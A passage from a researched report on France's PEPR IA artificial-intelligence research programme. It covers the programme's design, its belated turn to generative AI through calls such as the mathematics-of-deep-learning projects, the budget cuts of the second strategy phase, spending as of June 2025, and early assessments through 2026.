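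Prades and colleagues criticise both the rushed design phase and the slow process that followed. The mission letters they studied often arrived just before the holidays and left about two months for the design. The directors had little experience of running such programmes, no shared method and hardly any support, and their priority was to deliver something their superiors could approve. They then waited for long periods without news of the review or the political decision, which made it hard to keep partners involved. The evaluators recommend allowing three to four months for the design, with some funding.

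None of the eight programmes was PEPR IA, so these findings apply to it only by analogy. The timing was similar, since the AI pilots also received their letter shortly before Christmas and had two months. The parallel is weaker on preparation. Prades and colleagues found that the format suited well-organised fields such as quantum technologies better than scattered ones such as the cultural industries, and French AI research already had its institutes and networks by 2021, which must have made a quick consultation easier. The evaluation is not a usable source for the programme's aims, because its annex lists the objectives of the programme on future telecommunications networks under PEPR IA, apparently copied by mistake from the row above.

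The evaluators rate the design process as weak overall, but they found the resulting programmes scientifically solid and credit the directors with achieving this almost on their own. They also think the PEPRs gave the state a stronger way to direct research towards national goals.

Their most important criticism for a field like AI is that once ANR has signed the contract for a targeted project, the directors find it very hard to stop or redirect it. The format also has no second round of targeted projects halfway through. Open calls can partly make up for this, but they are slower and give the directors less control. In PEPR IA, the targeted projects account for about 59 per cent of the budget, and the pilots had chosen their topics by March 2022.

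## Generative AI, budget cuts and the first assessments, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight months after the pilots had submitted their plan for PEPR IA. None of the nine projects in that plan focuses mainly on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to the Cour des comptes, the pilots had consulted researchers widely, but generative AI had not emerged as a priority.

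LISN explains the omission by saying that generative AI was still "confidential" when the programme began. That was true for the general public but not for specialists, because GPT-3 had come out in 2020 and a consortium was already building Bloom on Jean Zay in 2021. The mission letter is probably a better explanation. Ministers had settled the subjects before the pilots consulted anyone, so researchers who wanted a separate theme for language models had no obvious place to propose one. The 252 replies are therefore weak evidence of what French researchers expected from generative AI.

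The projects also had more to do with generative AI than their titles suggest. The teams wrote their full proposals in March and April 2023, when ChatGPT was already well known in the field, and could still adapt the content, though not the topics. By August 2024, CNRS listed the frugality and reuse of generative models among SHARP's aims. Many methods for shrinking a neural network, or for training it across several data holders, also work on language models.

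The work on trust is harder to carry over to chatbots, because they rarely have a single correct output. Two correct replies may have no words in common, and adding or removing a "not" can make a reply dangerous. Researchers therefore have to define what counts as an error before they can prove that a chatbot is robust.

### The later calls for projects

The nine targeted projects were under contract and hard to redirect, so the pilots turned to the €12 million they had kept for later calls. They drafted two calls that would include generative AI, working with the same five experts who had helped them choose the nine topics. One call was for mathematicians who, according to LISN, did not yet realise that their specialities could be useful to AI. The other was for researchers in the humanities and social sciences, who would work with computer scientists.

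In August 2024 CNRS planned to spend €6 million on the mathematics of generative AI and €2 million on the humanities call, but a ministerial committee had not yet approved the plans. The humanities call was broad for its budget, as it was to cover the effects of generative models on work, law, ethics, the environment, business, cybersecurity and geopolitics. Its working title also included the aim to "accelerate the spread of AI", although the research might find reasons to slow it down. It is unclear whether this call opened.

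The mathematics call did go ahead, under the broader title "Mathematics of deep learning". SCAI announced it in November 2024, with grants of €600,000 to €1 million for projects lasting three to four years. ANR's *Appel à projets* (2025) lists the eight projects proposed for funding thirteen months later, which works out at an average of at most €750,000 each.

| Project | Subject | Coordinator |
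|---|---|---|
| Géné-Pi | Generative AI and mathematics | Université Paris-Saclay |
| MacLeOD | Machine learning on geometries and distributions | École polytechnique |
| MadLearning | Mathematics of deep learning, from theory to practice | Université de Toulouse |
| MAGICALL | Generative models and their loss landscapes | CNRS |
| PERSNET | Topological and statistical study of neural networks | Université Paris-Saclay |
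| PRODIGE-AI | Probability, geometry and generalisation for generative AI | Université Jean Monnet |
| TENSOR4ML | Tensor methods for machine learning | CNRS |
| THEOREM | Theory for better generative models | École polytechnique |

Four of the eight name generative AI or generative models in their titles. MAGICALL, for example, studies the "loss", the number that measures a model's errors during training. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, like walking downhill through a landscape. Mathematicians want to know why this so often produces a useful model, even though there are billions of weights to adjust and many valleys where the descent could end.

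*PEPR PRODIGE-IA*, a page by one of the research teams, MALICE, describes guarantees about how generative models work as still preliminary, while plagiarism and the amplification of bias have become pressing problems. Plagiarism is partly a failure to generalise, because a model may memorise its training photographs and return copies instead of learning what faces look like and drawing new ones. A test that checks only whether the pictures look real would not detect the copying.

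Qarma, a partner team, announced the project's acceptance in January 2026 in *PEPR IA PRODIGE-AI has been accepted!* (2026). The programme's first projects on the mathematics of generative AI thus started more than three years after ChatGPT came out. The work may still be useful, since theory dates more slowly than software, but it came too late to influence the generation of models that had prompted the call.

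The pilots were also considering calls worth another €4 million to €5 million on "changes of paradigm", including alternatives to transformers. When a transformer reads a text, it compares each word with all the earlier ones. That takes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 words and 50 million for 10,000. A state space model keeps a running summary x instead, and updates it with each new word u:

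xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

Training determines the matrices A and B. Each word takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, so a text ten times as long takes ten times the computation instead of a hundred. But the summary has a fixed size, so the model may lose details that a transformer could still look up. The subject suits a programme on frugal AI, but there is no clear sign that the pilots issued a call on it.

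### The chairs for researchers from abroad

The government had wanted about fifteen senior scientists from abroad, and the pilots set aside €12 million for their chairs, about €800,000 each. LISN says the chairs were also meant for French researchers who had left France for better conditions. In August 2024 CNRS described recruitment as under way, but it is unclear how many people the programme has appointed, if any.

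Two schemes with similar aims make the chairs harder to trace. AI Faculty France had €40 million for chairs at universities that agreed to create permanent posts. By June 2025 the state had spent nothing on it and had postponed it to the third phase of the national strategy. AI Rising Talents gives early-career researchers four years of funding to lead a programme. A CNRS booklet (2026) presents it as part of the national strategy but separately from PEPR IA.

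Recruitment would have been difficult in any case. The Cour des comptes says the salaries private companies offer AI researchers make it hard to attract them to academic careers. It also notes that much of the money for AI research and training pays for temporary jobs, which are unlikely to bring back researchers who have permanent positions abroad.

### A smaller budget and a fourth priority

In early 2023 officials added generative AI to the priorities of the second phase. The others were training and research; embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI; and the spread of AI in companies. According to the Cour des comptes, France then seemed almost entirely dependent on foreign technology for generative AI. But public finances were tightening and the government was reallocating money within France 2030, so it paid for the new priority partly by stopping some schemes and shrinking others.

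The largest cut fell on the AI Clusters, nine centres of research and teaching that include the four former 3IA institutes. Their budget went from €450 million to €360 million and their contracts from seven years to five. The auditors say the cut disrupted the selection of the centres and narrowed their projects.

France 2030 money for the whole phase came to €1,055 million, which the Cour des comptes describes as a third less than the government had announced in 2021. This probably exaggerates the cut, because the €1,545 million of public money in the 2021 table included ordinary ministry budgets, while the later figure covers only France 2030, which by then had absorbed PIA4. Compared with what the ministry expected in 2021 from France 2030 and PIA4 together, the cut is 16 to 22 per cent, depending on which of the ministry's two PIA4 figures one uses.

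PEPR IA kept its €73 million, about 7 per cent of the new total. The auditors give no reason, but timing may have helped protect it. ANR had signed the contracts for the nine projects by the end of 2023. The AI Clusters' budgets were still open to negotiation because the state did not commit money to them until November 2024.

The new priority received €136 million. The largest item, at €58 million, was a call for "digital commons", meaning open, reusable resources for generative AI. Another €40 million went to extending the Jean Zay supercomputer, which more than tripled its power, from 37 to 126 petaflops. The state committed that money six months after announcing the extension, compared with nearly two years for PEPR IA. Adding processors to an existing machine is much simpler than organising a national research programme, but the difference also shows that the state could move quickly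 when it saw an emergency. Even after the extension, researchers and companies asked for more than five times the computing time available.

The auditors consider the turn towards generative AI a success. They count about ten French companies in the field, up from one at the start of 2023, and cite rankings that put France first in Europe. PEPR IA contributed little to these results because its first projects were only just starting.

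### Spending by June 2025

The Cour des comptes gives the state of spending on 30 June 2025, twenty months after the first commitment to PEPR IA.

| € million | Planned | Committed | Paid | Paid as share of committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEPR IA | 73.0 | 61.5 | 25.0 | 41% |
| AI Clusters | 360.0 | 360.0 | 61.2 | 17% |
| All research and higher education | 687.9 | 525.4 | 136.3 | 26% |
| Generative AI and computing | 136.2 | 109.2 | 50.2 | 46% |
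| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 221.0 | 185.0 | 95.3 | 52% |
| Whole second phase | 1,055.2 | 830 | 289 | 35% |

The auditors criticise the low level of payments across the phase and blame the late start of most schemes. PEPR IA did somewhat better than average, having paid out 34 per cent of its total budget after 28 per cent of its six years. That is about what one would expect from a programme that spends much of its money on doctoral students.

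The state had yet to commit €11.5 million of the programme's money. This amount is close to the €12 million planned for later calls, and ANR had not yet chosen the mathematics projects. But the pilots had also planned €12 million for the chairs, so it is unclear from the amount alone whether the calls or the chairs were late.

### What the first results can show

PEPR IA had involved 150 researchers and recruited 150 doctoral students by 2025, according to the Cour des comptes. Conferences had accepted nearly 90 of their papers, two thirds of them at leading conferences. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the leading ones reject most submissions, so these roughly 60 papers suggest that the research is good. The total is little more than one such paper for each of the 50 or so teams, but most of the doctoral students had only recently started.

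The headcounts are less informative because the auditors may have repeated earlier numbers instead of making a new count. CNRS was already citing more than 150 researchers and more than 150 new doctorates in August 2024.

None of these counts shows whether AI has become more frugal, because a paper counts once whether its method halves a model's energy use or saves 2 per cent on a single test. A better measure would be how much energy, memory or data a model needs to reach a given accuracy, with and without the new method, including the energy used by compression itself. Progress on trust could be measured by how large a network can be before the proofs stop working, or by how often a defence survives an attack its designers had not foreseen.

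CNRS lists VNN-COMP 2024 among the programme's distinctions. This is a competition for software tools that prove or disprove, within a time limit, that given neural networks have certain properties. CNRS also mentions CaBRNet, a new open-source tool for explainable AI. Both are better evidence about trust than the number of papers, though a competition's test problems are usually much simpler than those posed by a driverless car.

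The counts also do not measure the programme's effect, because many of the teams were already strong and would have published without it. Some doctoral students have supervisors from two teams, so a better test would be whether laboratories that had never worked together now publish jointly.

The government's indicators for the second phase, adopted in 2024, are not much help either. The indicator for research is France's place in world rankings. For embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI, it is the total that French AI start-ups raise from investors, the same indicator as for generative AI. Investment in a start-up with a wasteful and unreliable model would therefore improve the score. The Cour des comptes adds that ANR selects and pays projects but still finds it a challenge to follow how they perform.

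### Frugal, trustworthy and embedded AI across the strategy

The auditors also judged the whole second phase on the three subjects that had shaped PEPR IA. They found real progress on frugality and trust, and mixed results on embedded AI. Most of their examples come from schemes other than PEPR IA.

On frugal AI, the Cour des comptes cites small language models, projects in about a dozen local authorities, and a reference framework by Afnor, the French standards body, that is becoming an international standard. CNRS says PEPR IA contributed to discussions on frugal AI with Afnor, which is the clearest link between the programme and these examples. Such a standard could also give researchers a common way to define and measure savings.

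The progress on trust consists mainly of new institutions for testing AI systems, which does not by itself make the systems trustworthy. France won a place in all five of the EU's tenders for AI testing facilities, where developers can try out their systems and check that they comply with the rules. It also created Inesia, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that brings together existing bodies, including Inria. The state planned €36 million for this work but had committed none of it by June 2025.

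Embedded AI had the weakest results. Large companies are adopting it quickly, but French hardware makers struggle to stand out from foreign competitors and to raise money. The 2024 indicators do not include the 2021 target for world market share. These results cannot be attributed to PEPR IA, because its chip projects stop at laboratory demonstrations and had been running for less than two years.

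### The third phase and the programme in 2026

President Macron announced a third phase of the national strategy in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. By then the state had paid out less than half of the money for the second phase. PEPR IA continued under its existing contracts, and in 2026 CNRS still listed the same budget and three themes for it.

New money has mostly gone elsewhere or has no published link to the programme. On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised another €655 million for AI from France 2030. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) lists infrastructure, computing power, research, companies and industry as the intended uses, but gives no separate figure for research.

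Two days later the government named 28 more winners of Pionniers de l'IA ("AI pioneers"), a call for AI projects. France 2030 will support the early stages of their work and have it audited in 2027. Such reviews let the state drop weak projects along the way, which it can hardly do with the targeted projects of a PEPR.

PEPR IA held its second annual conference in Rennes from 22 to 24 June 2026. The main subject was a review of the first nine projects, which was not independent because the programme organised it.

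In September 2026 Inria launched a research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. It has €13.5 million from France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The subject is close to PEPR IA's work on trust, but it also includes how to assess systems that are already in use and that their evaluators did not build, a question the 2021 plan left largely to others. The state chose to create a new programme instead of enlarging PEPR IA.

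France 2030 marked its fifth anniversary in December 2026. CNRS's *Cinq ans de France 2030* (2026) puts total PEPR funding at €3.3 billion. It acknowledges difficulties in setting up the programmes but says researchers valued the investment and want it to continue after France 2030 ends. CNRS leads or co-leads most of the PEPRs, so it has an interest in continued funding. PEPR IA's funding period ends in 2029, a year before PRODIGE-AI is due to finish.
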